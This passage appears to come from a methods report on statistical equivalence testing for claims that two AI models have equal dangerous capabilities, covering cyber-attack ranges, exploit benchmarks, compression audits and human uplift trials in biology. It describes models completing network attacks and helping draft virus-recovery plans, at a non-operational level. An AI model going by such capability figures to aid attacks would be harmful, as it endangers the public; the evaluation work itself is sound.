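The standard method is two one-sided tests. One tests whether model A could be better by *m* or more, and the other tests whether model B could be. If the testers can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they can conclude that the gap is smaller than *m*. To do this, they calculate the 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that it lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. For scores of 3 of 10 and 2 of 10, the interval runs from about −21 to +39 points, which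 extends well beyond a margin of 10 points in both directions, so the result doesn't show that the models are equivalent.

Drug regulators have used this approach for decades. To sell a generic version of a drug, a company usually has to give volunteers both the generic and the original and measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so it makes no difference which product comes first in the ratio. The limits are the same for most drugs, and a company can't widen them after a disappointing study.

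Suppose a generic delivers 97% as much of the drug as the original, with an interval from 76% to 124%. It fails because the study was too small to rule out a serious shortfall. A second generic that delivers 92%, with an interval from 86% to 98%, passes. It almost certainly delivers slightly less than the original, but the shortfall is too small to matter under the rule.

Two AI models can also differ significantly and still count as equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model that adjusts sound settings with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using ratings on a five-point scale and a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. It excluded zero, so there was probably a real difference, but it lay entirely within the margin, so the models counted as equivalent. With enough data, almost any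 two models will show a statistically significant difference. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for even a negligible effect to be statistically significant.

When no margin has been fixed in advance, it is useful to report the smallest one that the data support, as that study did. For the ten-run comparison, this margin is about 39 points, so the runs rule out only gaps larger than that. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports its results in the same way but warns that such a figure does not establish equivalence, because the margin was derived from the data. If the figure is larger than any defensible margin, the result is inconclusive.

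### From the margin to the number of runs

The number of runs depends on the standard error (SE), which measures how much the gap would typically vary if testers repeated the experiment. If both models have a success rate of *p* and each gets *n* independent runs, then:

SE = √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured gap. The test therefore passes only if the measured gap, in either direction, is smaller than *m* − 1.645 × SE. When the models are truly equal, measured gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the probability of passing is:

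power = 2Φ(*m*/SE − 1.645) − 1

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%, so that the test confirms parity four times out of five when parity is real. That requires Φ to be 0.9, which happens at *x* = 1.28, so *m*/SE has to be about 2.93 (2.926 before rounding). Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (2.926 / *m*)²

For success rates near 30% and a margin of 10 points, *n* = 0.42 × 29.26², or about 360 runs per model. AISI estimates that a range run costs $85, so the runs would cost roughly $31,000 per model.

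| Margin | Runs per model | Cost per model at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,439 | $122,000 |
| 10 points | 360 | $31,000 |
| 15 points | 160 | $14,000 |
| 20 points | 90 | $8,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. With fewer than 114 runs per model, a test at a 10-point margin could not pass even if both models scored exactly 30%, because the interval would extend past the margin. AISI's ten runs show how far a model can get through a network, which is their purpose, but ten is too few to support a parity claim.

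The figures in the table assume that the models are exactly equal, which two different models rarely are. If the true gap is 5 points and the margin is 10, the test must detect a difference of only 5 points, which takes about 1,040 runs per model. A company that wants to show only that its model is *no more capable than* another needs just one of the two tests, because it doesn't have to rule out that its model is much less capable. About 260 runs per model are then enough if the models are equal.

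### Many runs on one range

Spending $31,000 on 360 runs of The Last Ones would give a precise comparison of the two models on that network only. If one model happens to know the database software at step 12 and the other does not, the runs will measure the effect of that difference very accurately, but they won't show how the models would compare on a network with different software.

Testers need more ranges to make a claim about ranges in general. Suppose the gap between two models varies from range to range with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure). Even with unlimited runs on each range, the standard error of the average gap is 20 points divided by the square root of the number of ranges. For a margin of 10 points and 80% power, testers would need about 35 ranges. Experts have to build each range, so nobody is likely to do this soon, and until then a careful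 tester will state which range the claim covers.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, found that equivalence on one kind of task can be a poor predictor of results on another. They compared models' scores on logic puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points fixed in advance. Scores were equivalent on puzzles that translate directly. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean. But on a cipher puzzle that the researchers had to adapt to the Korean script, it scored 74.3% in English and 5.7% in Korean. More runs of the directly translated puzzles would not have revealed that gap.

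The same problem affects estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. AISI notes that its longer estimates are based on only six tasks, and that a larger sample could raise or lower them.

### What zero successes allow

When Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, its measured success rate was 0%. Its true rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the probability of 41 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^41. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

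(1 − *p*)^41 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%

At a rate of 7%, an attacker who tried 100 similar flaws would take over the target about seven times. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this rate, which is 7.3% here. The exact calculation for ten failures gives 26%, so GPT-5.5, which completed none of its ten runs of Cooling Tower, might still complete one in four.

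The bound of 7% is probably too low, because the tasks are not independent. A model that can't escape from V8's sandbox will fail on many of the flaws for the same reason. If the 41 flaws carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the bound rises to 26%. Neither bound applies to other software, where Kimi K3 might do much better.

These results are still strong evidence of a gap. The most capable models in CAISI's results averaged 20 of the 41 tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference between 20 and 0 runs from about 32 to 64 percentage points. Forty-one tasks are enough to reject parity when the gap is this large, but too few to show that a model lacks the ability. Testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

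### An audit of published parity claims

Compression stores a model's weights with less precision, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often claim that a compressed model is equal to the original, with a negligible loss in performance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, August 2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. One was ineligible under Singh's rules.

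None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that was just the result of the test. None released question-by-question results for the tests its claim relied on, so no outsider could rerun the comparison properly.

Eleven of the claims gave enough information for Singh to estimate whether the test was large enough for a margin of 2 points, and in ten cases it was. He had to assume how often the models disagreed, because no source reported it. He did not find that the claims were false. The main failure was in reporting, which is easy to fix because a file with the result for each question takes up a few megabytes.

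He also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of these, both models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of the 145 they had answered different questions correctly. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong, so a third of the results changed without affecting the score.

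For dangerous capabilities, it matters which tasks a model solves. If two models each exploit 20 of 41 flaws, they may exploit the same 20, or 40 different ones between them. In the second case, a defender who has fixed every flaw the reference model can exploit is still exposed to the other model.

Compression also affects government tests. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which seems to be the version Z.ai itself offers to users. CAISI checked that compression had not done much harm by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest. That was a sensible check for set-up errors, but it is weak evidence that the compressed version hacks as well as the full-precision one, because neither test involves hacking.

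Singh's paper includes tables of how many questions a test needs, but his formula gives numbers that are too low. In his main example, he compares two ways of compressing the same model. Their scores differ by 0.58 points, and they disagree on 17.66% of the questions. When both models answer the same questions, the standard error depends on how often they disagree:

SE = √(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points requires 2,730 questions for 80% power, assuming no true difference. The power formula above gives a different answer:

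- SE = √(0.1766 / 2,730) ≈ 0.00804
- *m*/SE = 0.02 / 0.00804 ≈ 2.49
- power = 2Φ(2.49 − 1.645) − 1 ≈ 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 60%

The formula includes a 20% chance of failure at one end of the interval but omits the equal chance at the other. Accounting for both, the test needs 0.1766 × (2.926 / 0.02)², or about 3,780 questions, for 80% power. The same correction adds about 39% to every number in his tables. His verdict on the ten large tests doesn't change, because they comfortably exceed the corrected requirement. The example used only 1,000 questions, so it could not have established equivalence at that margin even if the two scores had been identical.

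### Combined indices

Combining many tests into one number would avoid these separate comparisons. CAISI and Epoch AI both do this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

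CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using the values that best fit all the results. A model that solves hard tasks gets a high index even if it was never tested on easy ones. CAISI scales the index so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings. It fits one index for overall ability and another for hacking.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope for each benchmark, because scores rise faster with ability on some tests than on others. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, but a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The general index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), now draws on 41 benchmarks. The hacking index that showed Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 uses a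 modified version of the same method.

Such indices are useful for tracking progress over several years, since individual tests become saturated and testers replace them. They also show when one model is far ahead. But each model gets only one ability number, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. In CAISI's version, two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number get the same index, even if one solved the 20 easiest and the other the 20 hardest.

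CAISI's own results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview illustrate the problem. The last two rows are simple averages that CAISI did not use.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 285 capture-the-flag tasks | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Average, both tests counting equally | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| Average, weighted by number of tasks | 66.8% | 64.5% |

Mythos Preview is ahead if both tests count equally, but GPT-5.5 is ahead if every task counts equally. With a weight of 77% for the puzzles and 23% for ExploitBench, their combined scores would be exactly equal. Yet Mythos Preview is clearly better at building exploits, by 16.5 points with a standard error of less than 2.

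An index's uncertainty interval does not solve this problem. The wide interval around Kimi K3's index in July allowed for luck on ExploitBench's 41 flaws, but not for the possibility that the model was unusually good or bad at other kinds of hacking. The formula assumes that one number describes a model's skill at every kind.

An index can measure several abilities separately. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rates each model on four abilities, including solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and completing long practical tasks. It predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability version did. However, the average model or human group in the data had only about six scores, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Measuring more abilities requires more test scores per model,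 and few models have enough.

If testers rely on an index for a parity claim, they should convert the margin into index points. On a task that the reference model solves half the time, a margin of 10 percentage points is about 70 points on CAISI's scale (400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4)). The whole 90% interval for the difference between the two models' index scores would have to lie within ±70 points. Overlap between the models' separate intervals is not evidence of equality, and neither is a non-significant test.

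### One ability at a time

A better approach is to list the abilities that the claim covers and run an equivalence test for each. A claim that two models are equally good at hacking might require separate tests of finding flaws, building exploits and completing whole attacks. The testers can claim parity only if the models pass all of them. Drug regulators do much the same. They usually require a generic to match the original in both the total amount that reaches the blood and the peak concentration, because a drug with the right total but twice the peak could be dangerous.

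The most severe outcome should be decisive. If the models clearly differ on it, they are not equal. If the testers have too few results on it to tell, the parity claim is unproven, even if the models are equivalent on everything else.

Severe outcomes are often rare, so comparing how often two models achieve them takes many attempts. If the reference model achieves one in 5% of attempts, a margin of 10 percentage points would allow a new model to count as equal even if it succeeded almost three times as often. A margin of 2 points would be more reasonable but requires about 2,030 attempts per model. Testers who can't run that many should report an upper bound for each model, as with the zero successes on ExploitBench, and leave open whether the models are equal.

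Requiring the models to pass several tests does not make a false parity claim more likely, because if they differ in one ability by more than the margin, the test of that ability will still wrongly pass them at most 5% of the time. But it does make true parity harder to confirm. With three independent tests at 80% power each, equal models pass all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). Raising that chance to 80% takes about 500 runs or tasks per test instead of 360.

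### Cheaper designs

A small institute can't spend $31,000 testing each new model on one range, and if the standard is too expensive, people will keep making parity claims without meeting it. But testers can reduce the cost considerably.

Widening the margin is the simplest way to reduce the number of runs. With a 20-point margin, 90 runs are enough, at a cost of about $8,000 per model. That margin may be acceptable for high success rates, but it is much too wide for low ones.

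Pairing, or giving both models the same tasks, saves money without weakening the claim. Tasks that both models solve or both fail add nothing to the measured gap, and only disagreements create uncertainty. If the two models' results are independent and each model succeeds 30% of the time, a 10-point margin requires 360 tasks per model. If the results are paired and the models disagree on 20% of tasks, it requires 0.20 × (2.926 / 0.1)², or about 170. At roughly $10 a run, which AISI paid for long capture-the-flag runs in March 2026, that comes to $1,700 per model.

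Across Singh's comparisons, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of about four. Compressed copies of a model are unusually alike, so the reduction would normally be smaller for two companies' models. Pairing doesn't help with repeated runs of one range, because one model's first run has no particular connection with the other's.

The formula can also be used to estimate the margins that existing tests can support. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks. If each model had made one attempt per task and the models' results had differed on 20% of tasks, the test would have had 80% power only for a margin of about 16 points. For the eight expert tasks alone, the margin would have to be roughly 46 points. AISI made five attempts per task, which narrows these margins somewhat.

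Paired equivalence tests are already practical. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) set a margin of 5 points and compared two AI systems on the same 635 business rules. They found that a cheaper model with better software around it was equivalent to a stronger model with a plain prompt. A test with that margin and number of items has 80% power if the systems disagree on no more than about 18% of the items.

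To use pairing, testers have to keep the result for each task and record which results belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had answers to 5,000 questions under each of two conditions but had not linked them, so it had to base its equivalence test on the averages of three runs. A paired test would have required no more model runs.

Partial-progress scores help with long attacks, where each run is expensive. If testers record only completed attacks, a run that stops at step 3 and one that stops at step 30 both count as failures. McFadyen and colleagues instead score a model's progress on The Last Ones by how many of nine milestones it reaches.

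In AISI's first results, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and all 32 in three of ten runs, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps. Suppose the number of steps completed has a standard deviation of 8 across runs, a quarter of the full range. For a margin of 10% of the range, or about three steps, testers would need 2 × 0.25² × (2.926 / 0.1)², or about 107 runs per model. Those runs would cost around $9,000 instead of $31,000.

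But a margin of three steps measures something different from a margin of 10 points in the completion rate. Two models might both average 22 steps, one because it always gets stuck at step 22 and the other because it sometimes takes over the whole network and otherwise fails early. Only the second has shown that it can complete the attack. Partial scores therefore work well for comparing how far models usually get, but completed attacks need a separate comparison.

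Warning about a new model or rejecting parity usually takes much less testing than showing that two models are equal. The full cost falls mainly on someone who wants to relax safeguards on the grounds that the models are equal. A company that has just trained a leading model can afford even $122,000.

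## Measuring what people can do with each model

Most attackers are people, and two models that score the same on every automated test may not help a person equally. Suppose the child who wants the biscuits has two older cousins who are equally good at opening the kitchen latch. One tells her to push a ruler into the gap, then stops helping. The other watches her try, notices that she is holding the ruler too low, and corrects her. She gets into the pantry only with the second cousin's help.

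### Equal scores, unequal help

How much a model helps someone depends on how clearly it explains things, whether it catches mistakes, and how much skill the user needs to direct it. A test that gives the model a complete question and grades the answer measures little of this.

Catching mistakes matters most in long procedures. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and two models each give correct advice on 90% of them, so they would score the same on a written test. When the advice is wrong and the user reports an odd result, model A finds the error 80% of the time and model B finds it 20% of the time. If any uncorrected error ruins the work, people using model A finish 82% of the time (0.98^10) and people using model B finish 43% of the time (0.92^10).

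Something similar may have happened with two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long automated virology tasks, slightly below Claude Mythos Preview's 0.81 and 0.94. The two models scored almost the same on a set of virology questions with images. Yet a panel from the consultancy Deloitte judged Mythos 5 the more capable model overall, with better realism and self-criticism. Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. The panel's verdict is subjective, but it is a reason to doubt that models with similar scores gave similar help.

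How much a model helps also depends on the user's skill. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more expertise, although non-experts also did better with it than with the internet alone. If experts write all the prompts for a test, a model that only experts can direct may score the same as one that beginners can use.

### When a model can act alone

A trial with people is less important when the model can do the whole task by itself. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones without human help, so an attacker who can start such a run needs little further skill for that part of the crime. In that case, automated tests measure most of the danger directly. People still have to choose a target and turn access into money, and one model may give better advice on those steps than another.

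Biology experiments usually need a person to handle the cells. But in an OpenAI study using a simple and harmless system, GPT-5 improved a laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments while people only carried out its instructions. The more of this work a model can direct, the less a comparison of two models depends on what the user knows.

### A trial that could support parity

The most direct test of what people can do with each model is a randomised trial. Testers randomly assign participants to use model A, model B or only ordinary internet tools. If participants chose for themselves, the more experienced ones might all pick model A, making it seem more capable than it is.

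The internet group lets testers measure each model's uplift, but it cannot show whether any help could improve results on the task. If 5% of each group succeeds, the models may be equally useless, or the task may be too hard for even excellent help to make a difference in the time available. Testers could check this by adding a small fourth group with a human tutor. If the tutored group does no better than the others, the tie between the models is only weak evidence that they are equally capable.

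The task should be realistic and long enough that participants run into problems, since models are likely to differ in how well they help solve them. Testers can run a pilot to check that about half of participants succeed. Before the trial starts, they should publish the main outcome they will compare, the margin, and any measures of partial progress. Graders should not know which group each result came from.

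Novices and experts need separate comparisons because novices may benefit most from patient explanation and experts from rare knowledge. If model A is 15 points ahead among novices and model B is 15 points ahead among experts, a trial that combines equal numbers of both groups will show no overall difference between the models.

Several other conditions have to be the same for both models:

- **Safeguards.** As in automated tests, these should be off for a claim about ability and on for a claim about products. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on that test refused over 90%. With safeguards on, a trial would partly measure that difference.
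- **Training.** Participants should practise with their own model until their results stop improving. A fixed hour of practice favours whichever model is easier to learn, which is relevant to a novice's first week but not to a patient attacker.
- **Time.** Both groups should get the same number of working hours, spread over the same number of days. The testers should record when each person finishes, because a model that halves the time needed is more dangerous even if the final success rates are equal.
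- **Versions.** The testers should keep the same two versions throughout, even if the developers release better ones.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

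Participants worked alone, with a goal for each task but no instructions. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
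| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a benefit on its main outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have made success much rarer or more than twice as common.

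The main result's 90% interval runs from about −8 to +5 percentage points, so it would pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so a tool could more than double that rate and still count as no help under that margin.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

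The records also suggest why the benefit was not larger. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial compared people with and without AI, not one model with another. Participants could switch freely between models, and they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Comparing the success of people who mostly used Claude with that of people who mostly used Gemini would not show which model helps more, because participants chose their own models. The results also come from models more than a year old, so they cannot show how much current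 ones help.

Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Without them, the gap between the groups in success at growing cells widens from 14 points to 17 and becomes statistically significant. Counting dropouts as failures makes the groups look more alike, as missed pills do in a drug trial, and so makes parity easier to show. Future testers should require parity to hold both with and without the dropouts.

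### Other trials in biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at a computer instead of a laboratory bench. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of written and coding problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a difficult virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

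On most of the tests, however, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, the model scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. Participants had access to several models at once, so we cannot use this trial to rank the models either.

The system card for Mythos Preview describes a rare side-by-side trial. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Each participant had 16 hours over three days. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

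The plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. But the two models had scored almost the same on the two long automated virology tasks (0.81 to 0.79 on one and 0.94 to 0.91 on the other). With a margin of 5 points, the models would have appeared equal based on those scores.

The trial is too small to establish whether the models differ. If individual plans varied with a standard deviation of 2 errors, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.5 to 4.1 errors. With a standard deviation of 3, the interval would include zero. Anthropic does not mention random assignment. It says the Mythos Preview group had a version without refusals but does not say whether the Opus 4.6 group did. The best plan from each group had two critical errors, so the models may differ less for the most capable users.

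In an earlier trial, the group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 had done better than the Opus 4.6 group, with 5.6 errors. But the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. It is unclear whether the extra day, the choice of participants or the model made the difference.

The same system card describes a second trial, in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders considered the results consistent with those of earlier models. A company that had run only this trial might have reported no change from earlier models.

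Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with a defensive task in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, so the model may have made up for the missing expertise. This is a reason to test experts and novices separately, but it doesn't show how much the model added, because there were only three teams of each kind and none worked without AI.

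Few companies had published anything similar a year earlier. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven AI companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards, and Deloitte graded the plans.

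### Trials in cybersecurity

There is much less evidence about people for hacking, although it has many automated tests. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice who learned to solve capture-the-flag tasks with an AI agent, and reported faster progress. With only one learner, the study cannot show how much of that progress came from the AI, or whether another model would have helped as much.

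*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a model. But detecting intrusions is a defensive task, and a model that explains suspicious traffic well may be only average at building exploits. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) used data from a hacking competition to compare different degrees of human involvement, but still described the size of the benefit from AI as unclear. Neither finding would support a claim that two models help attackers equally.

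### When neither model beats the control group

Two models may differ greatly even if a trial finds no significant difference between either model and the internet.

In a hypothetical trial, three groups of 76 people attempt the same task using the internet, model A or model B. The success rates are 50% with the internet, 62% with model A and 38% with model B, which confidently gives bad advice. With groups of this size, a difference must be about 16 points to be statistically significant, so neither model differs significantly from the internet. The two models differ from each other by 24 points, which is highly significant, but a tester who never compared them directly would miss this.

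It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that two models differ because only one beats the internet group significantly. This would happen if 67% of people succeeded with model A and 64% with model B. The models would be only 3 points apart, and the trial would give no good reason to think that one is better.

Researchers can validly compare two models through a shared control group. If equivalence tests show that people using each model score within 5 points of people using only the internet, then the two models' scores are within 10 points of each other. But both tests must succeed, and with such a narrow margin they need far more participants than two tests that merely fail to find a difference.

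### How many people a trial needs

The formula for automated runs also works for people. At a success rate of 50% and a margin of 10 points, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 430 people per group, even if the models are exactly equal. With 76 people per group, the smallest margin that gives the same power is about 24 points. If half of the people using one model succeeded and nearly three-quarters of those using the other did, the difference would still fall within that margin.

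The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million (METR, 2026). In the same publication, one of the trial's senior authors argues that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. A third group of 76 people would be a cheap way to look for large differences, but a parity trial with three groups of 430 would need 1,290 people. At the first trial's average cost per person, it would cost about $16 million, although this is an overestimate because some costs are fixed. A separate trial with experts would cost extra, and experts are harder to recruit.

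Pairing also reduces the number of participants needed here, if each person does two similar tasks, one with each model, in random order. If 30% of people succeed with only one of the two models, a 10-point margin requires about 257 people in total instead of 860. Zhang and colleagues used a similar approach for ten of their participants, who alternated between working with and without AI. Pairing suits written plans better than laboratory work, because someone who has learned to grow cells with model A will still know how when they switch to model B.

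Graded outcomes also help. If plans vary with a standard deviation of 2 critical errors, as in the illustration above, testing for equivalence within a margin of one error requires about 70 people per group. Anthropic's groups of 10 and 12 could support a margin of 2.5 errors at best, which is larger than the difference the company found.

The length of a trial is harder to reduce than its cost. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial. One proposal from METR is to run trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do, and to rely on those tests for each new model in between. The proposal covers only releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

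### Cheaper substitutes

Written questions are the cheapest substitute for a trial, but the two 2026 biology trials suggest that they can greatly overstate what novices will achieve in a laboratory. Both trials used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. AI more than tripled accuracy on the written and coding problems but had no clear effect on whether participants finished the core laboratory tasks. The participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving to a laboratory.

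Expert forecasts did not correct for this. Before the results were known, biologists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The predicted 15-point gain did not appear, and even the internet group did worse than expected.

A parity claim depends on how models compare, so a written test could be useful even if it overstated every model's benefit, provided it still ranked them correctly. Nobody has established that written tests do this, because neither of these trials compared models. In two comparisons by Anthropic, the newer model had similar automated scores to the older one but better human results or expert ratings. This is discouraging, but two pairs of models from one company are too few to generalise from.

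Expert grading of plans comes closer to the real task, because the participant has to ask for help, judge the answers and put together a whole procedure. But Anthropic warns that even if one of its virology plans earned a perfect score, a large gap would remain between the plan and its execution. In the laboratory trial, AI helped people start tasks and get further, but did not clearly lead to more completed work. Grading plans would probably have shown a larger benefit than the trial did. Future laboratory trials could have every participant write a plan first, then check whether better plans lead to more successes.

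Testers can also replace the human participants with simulated users, which are AI models instructed to behave like novices. These are cheap enough to run hundreds of times per model, but they may show more expertise than real novices. A simulated novice might upload every useful photograph and spot a wrong DNA sequence, unlike many of the people in the laboratory. Neither 2026 biology trial included simulated users, so the trials provide no evidence of how well such users predict human results. Testers could measure this by adjusting the simulation to match the recorded behaviour of one group of real novices, then checking whether it predicts the results of a new group.

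For written plans, it may be simpler to test the models without users. Five plans that Mythos Preview produced on its own averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the 4.3 in plans by biologists who worked with it. If this holds in larger samples, comparing the models working alone would provide reasonable evidence about the plans a determined attacker could get. It would not show which model is better at guiding an unskilled person through hands-on work.

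### Ethical limits

Responsible testers will not ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues used harmless, unrelated materials, so completing every task would not have produced anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the trial, and an advisory board that included biosecurity experts authorised publication. Anthropic's participants only wrote plans, but the plans still need secure handling.

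Trials that use harmless stand-ins can make two models look equally capable when they aren't. Suppose a developer removes material about dangerous viruses from its model's training data but leaves the rest of biology. The model may help people with a harmless virus as well as a competitor's does but be much less useful with a dangerous one, and the trial would miss that difference. A trial can also underestimate a model that performs poorly with the stand-in but has unusual knowledge of the real threat. Testers can partly check for these errors by giving both models written questions on the sensitive steps, under secure conditions, and publishing only the scores.

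Hacking trials are easier to make realistic because participants can attack a sealed network with real flaws without harming anyone. But participants gain skills they could use elsewhere, so testers should screen volunteers, particularly for trials with experts. METR's author expects trials of experts working on new biological threats to need much more oversight than his own, and urges researchers to start piloting them now.

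## How parity claims have entered policy

A parity claim misleads a government if it goes beyond its evidence, officials believe it, and they decide differently as a result. Checking whether a claim was exaggerated is often easy, but finding out whether officials believed it is much harder because they rarely publish their reasons. In the cases below, a claim's influence is *documented* if officials gave the claim as a reason for a decision, *plausible* if it reached them and fits what they did, and *not shown* if no public evidence connects it to what they did.

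### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, and reported that it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. The evidence came from tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

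The policy debate was mostly about chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and some commentators took R1 as proof that the restrictions had failed. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were several months old, and that the restrictions now mattered more. One could have cited R1 in support of either of two decisions the administration made in 2025. In April it extended the restrictions to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and that summer it agreed to allow H20 sales again.

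DeepSeek's comparison did not cover hacking, although readers could easily take "as good as o1" to cover everything. CAISI later tested R1 on several abilities, along with a version of it that DeepSeek released in May 2025 and some newer American models. The table shows some of CAISI's results.

| Test | R1 (January 2025) | R1 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
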